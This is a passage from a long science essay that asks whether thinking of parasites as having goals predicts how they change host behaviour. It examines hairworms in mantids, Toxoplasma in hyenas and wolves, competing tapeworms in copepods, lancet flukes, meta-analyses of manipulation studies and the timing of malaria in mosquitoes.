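| They walk onto asphalt | No, they should avoid it | Yes |

The goal is shorthand for past selection, which took place before there were asphalt roads, so a careful forecaster would warn that predictions based on it might fail in new surroundings. But that warning doesn't identify which new surfaces are dangerous. We can use the light response to predict that dark asphalt will attract more infected mantids than pale cement, and it suggests that changing a road's surface could save worms.

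### Changes that the goal says nothing about

Hairworms also seem to change the shape of their hosts. Tani, Tsunoda and colleagues measured 39 adults of one mantid species and 53 of another in *Horsehair worm infection reshapes host trait architecture*. In the first species, infected females had narrower thoraxes for their size and infected males had shorter forewings. In the second, infected males had shorter leg segments, but the associations in females were weaker or reversed. Neither "it wants water" nor the attraction to polarised light gives a reason to expect these changes.

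Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the team compared many body parts across small groups of mantids. They might also affect the worm's success, since Tani and colleagues suggest that changes in shape could alter how infected mantids move. Calling a change neutral means claiming that it doesn't affect the parasite's success, and that claim needs evidence just as a claim of benefit does. Without that evidence, a forecaster could protect any prediction by calling every unexpected change neutral.

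The host's fate is a clearer case, at least once the worm has swum away. Crickets that don't drown can live for several months. Ponton and colleagues found that the crickets were still attracted to light three hours after the worm emerged but had mostly recovered by 20 hours. The team had predicted a recovery because the worm was no longer interacting with the cricket's body. They couldn't have predicted it from the worm's goal, because the worm had already reached the water.

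### Bold hyenas and wolves

*Toxoplasma gondii* needs cats to complete its life cycle, and it can make rodents less wary of them. It also infects many animals that cats seldom eat, and any changes in those animals' behaviour could be side effects.

*Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids* (Gering, Laubach and colleagues, 2021) studied spotted hyenas in Kenya, where lions are among the parasite's final hosts. The researchers found that eight infected cubs went closer to lions than seven uninfected cubs did. The estimated difference was large but uncertain. If an uninfected cub stopped 100 metres away, a similar infected cub would stop at about 46 metres, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 20 to 84 metres. The researchers found no such difference among 109 older hyenas.

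The team also looked at causes of death. Among 11 hyenas tested as cubs, lions killed all five infected ones and one of the six uninfected ones. Among 33 hyenas of all ages, lions caused 52 per cent of deaths in infected animals and 25 per cent in uninfected ones, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). These figures are shares of known deaths, so they don't show that infected hyenas died sooner or more often.

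Someone who assumed that *Toxoplasma* "wants a cat" could have predicted that the hyena cubs would be bold. But lions rarely eat the hyenas they kill, so it is unclear whether the boldness helps the parasite. Gering and colleagues suggest that lions might pick up the parasite from blood during a fight, or that scavengers might spread it from the carcass. They also consider "collateral manipulation", in which traits that evolved to influence other hosts also affect hyenas. Or the boldness could be a symptom of brain inflammation that selection never favoured. We can't tell which explanation is right from the attributed goal alone.

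The findings in wolves are even less related to the parasite reaching a cat. Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues (2022), in *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore*, used 26 years of records from Yellowstone National Park, where the parasite's final host is the cougar. They estimated that infection multiplied a wolf's odds of leaving its pack by about 12 and its odds of becoming a pack leader by about 46. The 95 per cent intervals run from 1.3 to about 100 for leaving and from just under 1 to about 2,100 for leading, so the size of either effect is very uncertain. They found no link between infection and cause of death, or between infection and approaching people, though they had few cases of wolves approaching people.

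Meyer and colleagues suggest that infected leaders may take their packs into areas with more cougars, where other wolves then become infected. This would give the parasite more hosts, but a cat would still have to eat one of them before the parasite could reproduce sexually. An observer who reasoned from the parasite's goal would have had little reason to predict that infected wolves would become leaders.

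These field studies also don't show that infection came before the boldness. A blood test shows whether an animal has antibodies on the day researchers catch it, not when it became infected. A wolf that was already bold might roam more widely, enter cougar territory and pick up the parasite there. About 37 per cent of wolves with moderate or high overlap with cougars tested positive, compared with 14 per cent of those with little overlap. The model of whether wolves left their pack controlled for sex, part of the park and time under observation, but not for overlap with cougars.

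An invented example shows how boldness could produce the correlation by itself. Suppose half of all wolves are born bold, and infection has no effect on behaviour. Bold wolves have a 40 per cent chance of infection and a 60 per cent chance of leaving their pack, while shy wolves have a 20 per cent chance of each. Two-thirds of infected wolves are then bold, compared with three-sevenths of uninfected wolves. As a result, about 47 per cent of infected wolves leave their packs, compared with 37 per cent of uninfected wolves.

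Researchers could learn more by testing the same animals repeatedly to see whether their behaviour changed after infection. Some doubt would remain, because a young wolf may become bolder with age and then both leave home and pick up the parasite. Infecting animals at random would settle whether the infection or the behaviour change came first, but would be hard to do with wild hyenas or wolves.

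### When the goal is not enough

A forecaster needs to know something about the mechanism when a cue appears without the thing it used to signal, as happens with asphalt, or when a parasite infects a host in which its effects didn't evolve. But the forecaster may not need to know much. Sawada and colleagues already knew that infected mantids often turned up on roads, but knowing the cue let them test whether the mantids preferred asphalt to cement without working out which nerve cells were involved.

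Knowledge of a parasite's goal may carry over to other hosts better than knowledge of its mechanism. European earwigs infected with the roundworm *Mermis nigrescens*, which belongs to a different phylum from hairworms, also enter water. An observer who knew that this worm needs to emerge in water could have predicted that, but the mantids' response to polarised light would have been an unreliable basis for that prediction. In *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects*, Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues (2026) found that 233 earwig genes differed in activity between late infection and water entry, but they describe the molecular basis of the behaviour as poorly understood. Coates and colleagues suggest that polarised light may matter less to crickets on the ground than to mantids in trees above the water. Until someone tests this,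 the deaths of mantids on asphalt are weak grounds for predicting that roads will be as dangerous to worms in crickets or earwigs.

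## Does it predict what happens when parasites share a host?

Wild animals often carry several parasites at once, and the goals that an observer attributes to those parasites can conflict. Suppose a copepod contains one tapeworm that is ready to infect a fish and another that arrived a week later. If a fish eats the copepod today, the older worm continues its life cycle and the younger one dies. If worms behave as though they had interests, the older worm should make the copepod more likely to be eaten, while the younger one should make it less likely. This is a demanding test because illness alone gives no reason to expect opposing effects, since two worms should simply make the host sicker than one.

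The conflict could end in several ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy copepod makes 25 moves a minute, one with a young worm makes 11, and one with an older, infective worm makes 27. A copepod with both worms would make 13 moves if the effects add up, 19 if the outcome is a halfway compromise, 11 if the worm with the stronger effect wins, and 27 if the older worm cancels the younger one's effect.

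The goals alone predict a conflict, but not which of these outcomes will follow. An observer might try to predict the winner from what each worm stands to lose. In a review of such conflicts, Hafer notes that a young worm will die if it loses, while an infective worm will only be delayed. By that reasoning, the young worm should resist harder, and the copepod should stay still.

### Two worms in one copepod

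The biologists Nina Hafer and Manfred Milinski ran the clearest tests. For *When parasites disagree* (2015), they used the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*, which makes copepods less active until it can infect a stickleback. They gave laboratory-bred male copepods a larva on day 0, on day 7 or on both days. Every other day from day 9, they dropped the plate holding the copepods by three millimetres to imitate a fish's failed attack. They then filmed the copepods and, without knowing which worms each one had, scored whether it moved during each two-second interval of a minute.

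Between days 13 and 17, copepods with only the older worm moved more than copepods with only the younger one, so these were the days of conflict. The 18 copepods with both worms behaved like those with only the older worm, and the younger worm had no detectable effect.

The older worm was also bigger, so its size might have explained the result. In a second experiment, Hafer and Milinski therefore added a group of 26 copepods that each had one older worm and two younger ones, whose combined volume was about the same as the older worm's. The younger worms still had no detectable effect.

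This is odd, because the young worm has the stronger effect when it is alone. Copepods with a single older, infective worm moved about as much as uninfected ones, so when the older worm overrode the younger one, it returned the host's activity to normal.

*Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* (2016) extended the test to the roundworm *Camallanus lacustris*, which makes its host less active before becoming infective at about 11 days. Hafer and Milinski again infected copepods a week apart and analysed 390, with 40 in every group but one. The table combines the results of both papers.

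| Infective worm | Young worm | Copepods with both worms |
|---|---|---|
| Tapeworm | Tapeworm | Like those with only the infective worm |
| Roundworm | Roundworm | Like those with only the infective worm |
| Roundworm | Tapeworm | Like those with only the infective worm |
| Tapeworm | Roundworm | In between |

Just after the drop, copepods in the last pairing moved more than copepods with only a young roundworm, but 14 minutes later they did not. They always moved less than copepods with only the infective tapeworm.

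So the forecast was right about the conflict but wrong about the winner. Hafer-Hahmann also found in pooled data that mature parasites dominate mixed infections. In all four pairings, one worm needs a fish to eat the copepod now and the other needs the copepod to survive for now. Because these goals are the same each time, they can't explain why the young worm lost completely in three pairings while the fourth ended in a compromise. The difference may come from the roundworm's stronger effect on copepods.

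### Why the older worm wins

A maturing worm has to stop suppressing its host's activity. Hafer and Milinski suggest that if it does so by releasing a substance into the copepod's body, the same substance may also stop the effect of any younger worm there. That would explain why adding a second young worm made no difference, and it wouldn't require the worms to have evolved any way of fighting each other. It could even work between a tapeworm and a roundworm, if both suppress activity in a similar way. Nobody has identified the substance, so this remains a guess.

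One can also rescue the goal-based forecast by calculating the stakes more carefully. Suppose the younger worm will become infective in k days and the copepod survives each day with probability s. If the older worm wins, a fish eats the copepod at once. If the younger one wins, no fish eats it for k days, but it may die of something else. The older worm's chance of reaching a fish then falls from 1 to s^k if it loses, and the younger worm's falls from s^k to 0. The younger worm has more to lose only if

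s^k > 1/2

With the seven-day gap in these experiments, the younger worm has more to lose only if s is above about 0.91. If s is 0.95, the younger worm stands to lose 0.70 and the older one 0.30. If s is 0.85, they stand to lose 0.32 and 0.68. *When parasites disagree* argues similarly, but in words, that selection won't favour resistance in a young worm whose host will probably die before the worm matures. The argument is sound, but it came after the result. To turn it into a forecast, someone would have to measure how long infected copepods survive in ponds and then predict the winner in other species.

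The older, infective worm had always arrived first, so its advantage could be due to arriving first rather than to its stage of development. More active copepods are easier prey for sticklebacks, but Hafer and Milinski measured movement and did not count how many copepods with two worms the fish ate.

Worms of the same age have the same interests, so an observer would expect them to reinforce each other's effect on the host. Two infective tapeworms did make copepods more active than one did, though the difference was only just detectable (p = 0.049 and 0.026 in two comparisons). Hunger could also explain this extra activity, since two growing worms use more energy than one. Two young tapeworms did not make copepods less active than one did, which may be because a copepod that hardly moves can't feed, and that would be bad for the worms inside it.

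### Thorny-headed worms and other rivals

In 2010 Dianne and colleagues tested amphipods infected with thorny-headed worms (*Pomphorhynchus laevis*) of different ages. Healthy amphipods avoid light, which suits a young worm, but the worm makes its host less averse to light once it can infect a fish. If a young worm could counter an infective worm in the same host, it should restore the aversion. According to Hafer, the infective worm dominated, though the young one might have weakened its effect slightly. The amphipods came from the wild and could have been exposed to other parasites earlier. The result tentatively agrees with the copepod experiments, though the possible weakening would fit the resistance that the young worm's goal predicts.

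Conflicts between species look different. Amphipods sometimes carry both *P. laevis*, which needs a fish, and *Polymorphus minutus*, which needs a waterbird and makes its host swim higher. Cézilly and colleagues found that wild amphipods with both worms swam at intermediate depths but reacted to light like those with only *P. laevis*. The same pair of goals therefore led to a compromise in depth, while the effect of *P. laevis* prevailed in the reaction to light. The compromise may suit neither worm, since an amphipod halfway up could be too high for some fish and too low for some ducks.

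The reasoning about stakes works best for *Dictyocoela*, a single-celled parasite that passes from a mother amphipod to her young and gains nothing if a bird eats its host. Amphipods with both *Dictyocoela* and the worm *P. minutus* swim only about as high as those with *Dictyocoela* alone, as if *Dictyocoela* had cancelled the worm's effect. Similarly, amphipods with a fluke that needs a bird behave more normally if they also carry certain roundworms, which die if a bird eats the host. But both findings come from natural infections. When researchers removed the roundworms and put them back, the amphipods' behaviour did not change as expected. Perhaps amphipods that behave normally are more likely to pick up roundworms.

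### A young worm that makes things worse

The tapeworm that makes copepods less active goes on to live in sticklebacks, where a young worm again needs its host to stay alive. In *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, Hafer and Milinski (2015) used the conflict between young and older worms to find out how the parasite makes fish bolder. If each worm changes the fish's behaviour to suit its own needs, adding a young worm to an older one should make the fish more cautious or leave it unchanged. If infected fish take risks because they are hungry, a second worm of any age should make them bolder still.

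The researchers fed sticklebacks infected copepods on day 0, on day 31 or on both days. They then tested 110 fish up to four times, ten days apart, by dipping a model heron's head into the tank while the fish was feeding. In the first two trials, fish with both worms ate more after the simulated attack than fish with only the older worm, and in the fourth they resumed feeding sooner. In the first trial even the older worm was usually too small to infect a bird, so the risks the fish were taking could have killed both worms.

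Hafer and Milinski consider it unlikely that the younger worm was helping because it could already survive in a bird. A worm normally needs to weigh about 50 milligrams to reproduce, and nearly all the younger ones should have been below 25 milligrams in the first three trials. An earlier study found that no worm of that size established itself in a bird.

A second experiment was meant to test hunger directly, but its results are less convincing. As the hunger explanation predicts, well-fed fish hid for about as long whether or not they were infected. But infection didn't change how long starved fish hid either, so the experiment couldn't show whether food makes infected fish less bold. Hafer and Milinski suggest that these fish, which were older and larger than those in the first experiment, could more easily sustain a worm.

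The attributed goal still clearly failed to predict the result of the first experiment. The experiment also shows that conflict between parasites can be a useful test, because an infective worm that makes a fish hungry and one that steers it look much the same when each is alone in its host.

### Hitch-hikers

A parasite might also benefit from another parasite's manipulation of the host. In 1997 Thomas and colleagues proposed the "hitch-hiker" hypothesis, in which a parasite that doesn't manipulate its host preferentially infects hosts that another parasite has already manipulated. If both need to reach the same bird, the hitch-hiker can do so without manipulating the host.

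An observer who thought of parasites as agents could easily have come up with this, and would also expect parasites to avoid hosts in which another parasite works against them. Hafer's review reports that studies of wild hosts have mostly failed to find this avoidance. Parasites with similar interests do seem to occur together more often than expected by chance, but the review warns that parallel life cycles could be the cause.

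For example, suppose that half of all amphipods live near a bird colony, and that two flukes each independently infect 40 per cent of these. The other half live elsewhere, and each fluke independently infects 10 per cent of them. Overall, 34 per cent of amphipods with the first fluke also have the second, compared with 22 per cent of those without it. This difference arises because both flukes come from the same birds, even though neither prefers hosts that have the other.

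So the existing associations are compatible with hitch-hiking but provide little support for it. A better test would let the supposed hitch-hiker's larvae choose between manipulated and normal hosts from the same place. Even if the larvae infected more of the manipulated hosts, they would not need to recognise them, because larvae that swim near the surface would meet more amphipods that another parasite had sent there.

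### Whose goal does the fluke in the brain serve?

The lancet fluke in an ant's brain loses its own chance of infecting a sheep, so a prediction based on the goal we attribute to it depends on how closely it is related to the other larvae in the ant.

In *Clonemate cotransmission supports a role for kin selection in a puppeteer parasite*, Criscione and colleagues (2020) compared the genes of flukes in the brains and abdomens of the same ants. They found that genetically identical larvae enter ants together and that the fluke in the brain is often a clone of some in the abdomen. A group of clones comes close to Okasha's unity of purpose, since whatever spreads one member's genes spreads the others'.

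In the earlier calculation, Hamilton's rule favours manipulation by a brain fluke with nine clones in the abdomen and no other relatives there if it raises the ant's chance of delivery by more than 11 per cent of its former value. With one clone, manipulation has to more than double that chance, and with none the rule never favours it. Relatedness in this calculation counts only gene sharing above the average for the fluke population, as the review *War and peace* explains. If every fluke in a pasture belonged to one clone, saving a clonemate would give the brain fluke's genes no advantage over rival genes.

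An agent that wanted to spread its genes would check for relatives before giving up its own chance to reproduce. The fluke doesn't seem to, since a larva settles in the head even when it is alone in the ant. It seems to follow a rule that spreads its genes on average because the other larvae in the ant are often its clones. One could test this by feeding ants mixtures of unrelated larvae. The goal of spreading genes, taken literally, predicts that no larva will enter the brain, while the rule predicts that one will.

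A related problem is that some ants have several flukes in the brain. *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface* describes scans of one such ant, in which only the foremost fluke touched the brain tissue. If a fluke must touch the tissue to control the ant, the others lost their chance to reproduce without helping to steer it.

Kinship could matter in hairworms too, because a mature worm that drives its host into water will probably kill any young worms inside. Dowle, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic insights into kin selection and developmental conflict in co-occurring hairworm parasites*, collected 23 infected cave wētā (cricket-like insects) in New Zealand, ten of which had more than one worm. They analysed worms from nine of these ten hosts and found close relatives in two and only unrelated worms in seven. One wētā contained a mature worm and an unrelated immature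 one.

Nobody knows whether hairworms can interfere with each other, so they are a good subject for a prediction recorded before anyone runs the experiment. Someone who considered what each worm stands to lose might predict that an unrelated young worm will delay the host's jump, while someone who generalised from the copepods would predict that the host will jump when the older worm is ready. If close relatives usually enter a host together, as the similar sizes of the worms in the two related pairs suggest, they will mature at about the same time and rarely conflict over when the host should jump.

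### Breeding better manipulators

All these forecasts assume that selection can act on a parasite's effect on its host. This requires heritable differences between parasites. In a standard formula from animal breeding, the change in a trait after one generation, R, depends on how far the chosen parents differ from the average, S, and on heritability, h²:

R = h² × S

Suppose a breeder selects worms whose copepods make 10 more moves a minute than average. If copepods infected with the selected worms' offspring make 3 more than average, heritability is 0.3. If heritability were zero, selecting worms would not change how active their copepods are, so saying that worms "want" active copepods could not be shorthand for selection on the worms.

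Nina Hafer-Hahmann, who had published the copepod experiments under the name Hafer, tested this with *S. solidus*. She reproduced the worm's whole life cycle in the laboratory and filmed infected copepods to measure their response to a disturbance (Schnydrig 2019, *Evolutionary nightmare*). She bred one line from worms whose copepods were very active and another from worms whose copepods were less active. The difference in copepod activity between the lines grew with each of three generations, so the worm's effect on its host's activity is heritable and selection can change it.

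This supports Dawkins's idea that a host's behaviour can be part of a parasite's extended phenotype. It doesn't show that past selection favoured the behaviour because it got worms into fish, since a by-product can also be heritable. For example, if some worms inherit a tendency to take more energy from their hosts, and hungry copepods swim more, breeding from those worms would also produce more active copepods.

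Hosts have interests of their own. Hafer‐Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, did the reverse experiment, breeding copepods for resistance or susceptibility to the worm's effect. The copepods responded to selection, but partly because their ordinary activity level changed. A copepod that starts out less active can look resistant even if the worm affects it as much as before.

Selection did no obvious harm to the worms. This is hard to explain by reasoning from the goal, because if worms can manipulate their hosts more strongly without harm to themselves, they should already have evolved to do so. The harm may occur only outside the laboratory. A very active copepod in a pond could attract predators in which the worm can't live, and the experiment had no such predators.

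## What do the experiments show when they are pooled?

The experiments described so far are a small part of the published research, and striking cases attract more attention than dull ones. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining all the studies that meet stated criteria, with more weight on the more precise results. Hafer-Hahmann's meta-analysis of February 2026 combines 1,635 comparisons of infected and uninfected hosts from 207 studies, covering 82 kinds of parasite and 80 kinds of host. It includes only worms that need their next host to eat the current one, so it leaves out fungi, hairworms and *Toxoplasma*.

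### Turning behaviour into a score

Hafer-Hahmann expressed each result as Cohen's d, with a positive sign if the infected hosts' behaviour or appearance should make them easier prey and a negative sign if it should make them harder prey. If infected amphipods leave their shelter more, for example, d is positive whatever the age of the worm. If worms "want" to be eaten once they are infective but not before, d should be positive for infective worms and negative for immature ones.

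The sign of an effect usually depends on a biologist's judgement, because only 74 of the 1,635 comparisons measured predation directly. That judgement can be hard, as with Hammerschmidt's slower copepods, which might have been easier prey or safer.

Hafer-Hahmann also didn't require evidence that a change was manipulation. Biologists disagree about how to tell manipulation from side effects, so she included any change that could plausibly help the parasite by altering the host's risk of being eaten. A positive average would show that infected hosts tend to behave as the goal predicts, but not that selection favoured the behaviour for that reason, since a host that is merely ill may also be easy to catch.

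### Half of the timing forecast comes true

The table compares the estimates with the forecasts an observer could have made from the goal. The predator rows describe the conditions in which researchers tested the hosts.

| Comparison | Forecast from the goal | Estimated d | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infective worms | Positive | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 |
| Immature worms | Negative | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 |
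| Worms becoming infective | In between | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.70 |
| Right predator, or a general sign of danger | Positive | 0.63 | 0.25 to 0.99 |
| Dead-end predator | Zero or negative | 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.87 |
| No predator | No clear forecast | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.66 |

An effect of 0.72 is as large as the one in the invented bold-snail example, where infected and uninfected snails still overlapped a good deal, while 0.08 is close to zero.

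The result for immature worms goes against the model by Parker and colleagues, in which protection evolves more readily than exposure. It also weakens the case for attributing a goal to the worms. Illness alone would not easily explain a switch from protecting the host to exposing it as the worm matures. But the pooled data show only an increase, from almost nothing to 0.72, which illness could also produce if larger worms make their hosts sicker.

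The average for immature worms may hide real effects in opposite directions that cancel out. There is some evidence for this, since the pairing of worm and host accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in the effects of immature worms, but only 1.5 per cent for infective ones. The tapeworm that protects copepods but not sticklebacks shows how much the host can matter. If effects do cancel out, forecasts based on the goal would be right for some pairs and wrong for others, and the forecaster couldn't tell which from the goal alone.

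The whole forecast may work for thorny-headed worms. Fayard, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues (2020), in *Magnitude and direction of parasite‐induced phenotypic alterations*, pooled 279 estimates from 81 studies of 13 species. Immature larvae tended to have about as large an effect as infective ones, but in the opposite direction. The researchers advise caution because they had few estimates for immature larvae.

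The two meta-analyses are not independent, because Hafer-Hahmann included data from the earlier one. Fayard and colleagues counted changes in the host's reproduction and immunity, which Hafer-Hahmann left out. She found that the type of worm did not help to predict the effects of immature parasites. So there is some support for predicting protection in thorny-headed worms, but little evidence that they differ from other worms in this respect.

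### Effects near a predator

Infection had a clearly larger effect when the right predator, or some general sign of danger, was present than when there was no predator. This makes sense if the worm has a goal, because a reckless host is no use to the worm without a predator to eat it, and recklessness may have drawbacks. Hafer-Hahmann suggests a similar explanation.

But a host that failed to notice danger would produce the same pattern. Healthy animals often hide when they smell a predator, as the amphipods did with trout. An infected animal that keeps behaving as before will then differ more from the healthy ones than it did in clean water. The pattern also appeared with immature worms, although their effects were never clearly different from zero. The goal would lead us to expect the opposite for immature worms, since they most need their hosts to be cautious when a predator is nearby.

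The estimate for dead-end predators falls between those for the right predator and no predator. Hafer-Hahmann reports a clear difference only between the right predator and no predator, so the data neither show nor rule out that the worms' effect is specific to the right predator. The dead-end estimate comes from only 79 comparisons in 20 studies, and the "right predator" group also includes general signs of danger, such as a simulated attack. The intervals for dead-end and right predators overlap, but this doesn't show that the effects are the same, since the intervals for the right predator and no predator also overlap even though those two conditions clearly differ.

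The estimate of 0.47 is above zero, which counts against the strict forecast that infection should not expose hosts to dead-end predators. This fits the model by Seppälä and Jokela, in which exposing the host to such predators can still benefit the parasite.

### Conditions that should matter but don't seem to

According to the cost-benefit models, manipulation should be stronger where predation is rare or hosts' lives are short. Hafer-Hahmann tested 11 traits that might matter, including the host's lifespan, size and position in the food chain, the kind of animal the worm needs next, and where the worm lives in the host. None clearly improved the predictions. Worms that need a bird next seemed to have stronger effects than those that need a land vertebrate, usually a mammal, but the evidence that the next host mattered disappeared when she removed outliers.

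This is a harder test for the models than for the simple goal, because it concerns the strength of an effect as well as its direction. It is also rather crude, because none of the traits measures predation and most have a single value for a whole species. A stickleback in a lake full of herons counts the same as one in a lake with none. Hafer-Hahmann cites one study that compared local conditions and found that a thorny-headed worm tended to manipulate amphipods less where there was a greater mass of fish, as the models predict.

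Ancestry explained even less of the variation, with the parasites' family tree accounting for 0.3 per cent and the hosts' for 2.8 per cent. If related worms don't have especially similar effects, knowing what a worm's close relatives do is little help in predicting what it will do, and manipulation has probably evolved many times. Poulin listed such convergence in 1995 as a sign of adaptation.

### Results that nobody published

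Publication bias can make goal-based forecasts look more accurate than they are, and it should be easiest to see in small experiments. A small experiment gives an imprecise estimate, so it usually reaches statistical significance only if the effect it finds is large. If researchers or journals discard small experiments with disappointing results, the small ones that remain will show larger effects than big experiments do.

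Hafer-Hahmann found this pattern. Across all the worms, d rose by about 1.45 for each increase of 1 in its standard error, a measure of imprecision. The standard error is about 0.5 for an experiment with 8 animals in each group and about 0.2 for one with 50 in each group. The smaller experiment's d would therefore tend to be about 0.44 higher, more than half of the 0.72 estimated for infective worms.

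With immature worms the slope was negative, so less precise studies reported more protection. In both cases, the less precise studies tended to report larger effects in the direction the parasite supposedly "wants".

Part of the slope could come from the arithmetic and not from missing studies. The standard error of d is

SE = √[ (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂)) ]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of infected and uninfected hosts. Because d appears in the formula, a large effect has a larger standard error even if the number of animals is the same. With 10 animals in each group, the standard error is 0.45 when d is 0 and 0.65 when d is 3. Small experiments might also find larger effects for honest reasons, for example if researchers use fewer animals when they already know that the effect is strong.

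Hafer-Hahmann included the standard error in all her models to allow for the bias, but her estimates could still be too high. The software she used normally gives the effect for a study of average precision. If she kept that setting, and the average standard error was, say, 0.3, the same slope would imply a d of only about 0.28 for infective worms in an extremely large study. That figure is an extrapolation beyond any real experiment, but it shows that the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

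### Effects that shrank with time

Publication bias can also change over the years. In *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites*, Poulin (2000) examined 137 comparisons from 30 studies published in the roughly three decades after biologists began to take the idea of manipulation seriously in 1972. Later studies tended to find smaller effects among the 107 comparisons in which the parasite needed a predator to eat its host (a rank correlation of −0.39, where −1 would be a perfectly consistent decline). There was no clear trend among the other 30, in which the parasite would not obviously benefit from a change in the host's behaviour.

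Poulin suspected that supporting evidence was easy to publish while the idea was fashionable, and that weaker results were published only after critics had proposed other explanations. Sample sizes hadn't changed significantly, so larger samples don't explain the weaker results.

Effects may also have shrunk partly because the earliest studies happened to focus on thorny-headed worms, which have unusually dramatic effects. This can't be the whole explanation, because effects also shrank among the 76 comparisons that involved these worms. It better explains the decline in a second set of data, 14 estimates of how much more often the right predator caught infected hosts. Five of the first six estimates came from thorny-headed worms, compared with one of the last eight. A growing willingness to publish failures can't explain this decline, because all 14 estimates were statistically significant.

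Poulin looked only at the size of each change in behaviour, not its direction, so the decline doesn't show that goal-based forecasts became less accurate. The paper also cites an awkward result from his 1994 meta-analysis, in which the parasites that affected behaviour most were those that didn't seem to benefit. He thought publication bias might partly explain that as well. Either way, a large change in behaviour is not in itself a sign that the parasite benefits.

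The decline seems to have stopped. Hafer-Hahmann found no trend with publication year for infective worms or for all worms together, and other recent meta-analyses haven't found one either. For immature worms, d may have fallen by about 0.03 a year, with later studies reporting more protection, but the evidence was inconclusive. If the trend is real, it is possibly because theorists had given biologists reason to expect protection. Poulin describes something similar in research on sexual ornaments, where published estimates of heritability rose just after theorists had shown that heritability should be high.

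### Wild infections and experimental ones

Infective worms had a larger effect in hosts that caught them naturally (d = 0.85) than in hosts that researchers infected (d = 0.47). Hafer-Hahmann is cautious about this difference, because adding the source of infection to her model didn't clearly improve its predictions.

If the difference is real, some of it could be due to behaviour that came before infection, as with the Yellowstone wolves. An animal's behaviour affects its exposure to parasites, as the meta-analysis *Active, explorative and infected* (2026) notes. Wild hosts may also carry more worms, or carry them longer.

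The estimate for experimental infections, which largely avoid the problem of earlier behaviour, is lower but still clearly positive, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.74. So infective worms seem to change their hosts in the direction the goal predicts, by roughly half a standard deviation before any further correction for publication bias.

### Animals that predators ate

The comparisons that measured predation directly are the best check on the judgements behind the other 95 per cent. For infective worms, 65 such comparisons from 32 studies give a d of 1.04, with an interval of 0.31 to 1.82. This is at least as large as the effect on behaviour, which suggests that biologists usually judge correctly which behaviours make a host easier to catch. For immature worms, there are only eight comparisons, and they give a d of −0.13, with an interval of −0.82 to 0.59. That is consistent with anything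 from strong protection to moderate exposure.

Few researchers have done this kind of experiment. *Hooking the scientific community on thorny-headed worms*, a review, counts at least five species of thorny-headed worm whose suitable final hosts eat infected prey more often than uninfected prey, and says that such evidence is rare for other groups of parasites. Poulin and Maure (2015) noted that reviews and theoretical papers on manipulation had increased disproportionately in the previous decade, while the number of experimental studies had grown only steadily.

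A broader meta-analysis, *Resetting our expectations for parasites and their effects on species interactions* (Hasik, de Angeli Dutra and colleagues, 2022), pooled 154 studies of how infection affects the outcome when hosts meet predators, competitors or plant-eaters. Parasites that need a predator to eat their host made hosts fare worse against predators by 0.80 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 1.56). Across parasites of all kinds, predators were neither more nor less likely to eat infected prey.

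If illness alone made animals easy prey, most parasites should have this effect. Some predators avoid infected prey, which can be poor food. Parasitoids are larvae that grow inside a host and die if it is eaten too soon. Insects carrying them tended to survive predators slightly better, though this could be chance. The pattern is what one would predict from the parasites' goals, but the evidence is not strong, because a test of whether the effects on predation and other interactions depended on the type of parasite was not significant (p = 0.11).

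Hasik and colleagues found no publication bias, and no difference between hosts that were already infected and hosts with controlled infections. That may not contradict Hafer-Hahmann. They looked for bias across many kinds of parasite and interaction, for which researchers expected different results, so biases in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

They also tested whether infected hosts respond to predators more uniformly than healthy hosts do, as they should if a parasite steers its host towards one particular behaviour. The team divided the infected hosts' coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) by the healthy hosts' and took the natural logarithm of the ratio. A negative number means that the infected hosts were more uniform. Suppose predators eat an average of 20 healthy hosts per tank, with a standard deviation of 10, and 30 infected hosts, with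 a standard deviation of 6. The coefficients are 0.5 and 0.2, and the logarithm of 0.2/0.5 is about −0.92.

Parasites that need a predator to eat their host had no clear effect on this measure, so the forecast failed. The forecast may have been a poor one, because a parasite gains from a higher chance of reaching the right predator whether or not all infected hosts behave alike. Infected hosts also differ in how many parasites they carry, which few of the studies reported. If heavily infected hosts changed a lot and the rest changed little, the infected group would become more varied, even if every parasite changed its host's behavior in the same direction.

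## When does a correct prediction rest on a wrong explanation?

Malaria parasites (*Plasmodium*) travel between hosts in mosquitoes. They face the same timing problem as a tapeworm in a copepod, although they don't need a predator to eat the mosquito. For up to two weeks after a mosquito drinks infected blood, the parasites inside it are too immature to infect anyone. Then the infective stage, the sporozoite, moves into the salivary glands, and the next bite can pass it on. Finding and taking blood is the most dangerous thing a mosquito does. An observer who assumed the parasite "wants" to reach another animal would therefore predict that infected mosquitoes feed less at first and more later.

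Since the 1980s, biologists have found both changes. Mosquitoes with immature parasites give up on a meal sooner, while those with sporozoites keep trying for longer and probe the skin more often. The pooled data on worms supported only the later half of this forecast, so malaria looks like one of the best successes for attributed goals. But the observer probably also assumed that the parasite holds the mosquito back until the parasite is ready and then sends it out to bite, and that explanation could be wrong even though the forecast was right.

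### The same change without the parasite

Cator, George and colleagues (2013), in *‘Manipulation’ without the parasite*, let female *Anopheles stephensi* mosquitoes feed on healthy mice or mice infected with a rodent malaria parasite. In one test they released 30 mosquitoes at a time into a five-metre mesh enclosure, with Cator at the far end as bait, and counted how many approached within an hour. In another, they tested mosquitoes singly, giving each four minutes to start searching for Cator's hand at the other end of a tube. About a week after the meal, mosquitoes that had fed on infected mice were less likely to approach than controls, but they were more likely to approach once sporozoites should have formed. Their palps, a pair of organs beside the mouth that detect smells, also responded to a host odour more weakly than those of controls from day 4 to about day 11, and more strongly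 after day 14.

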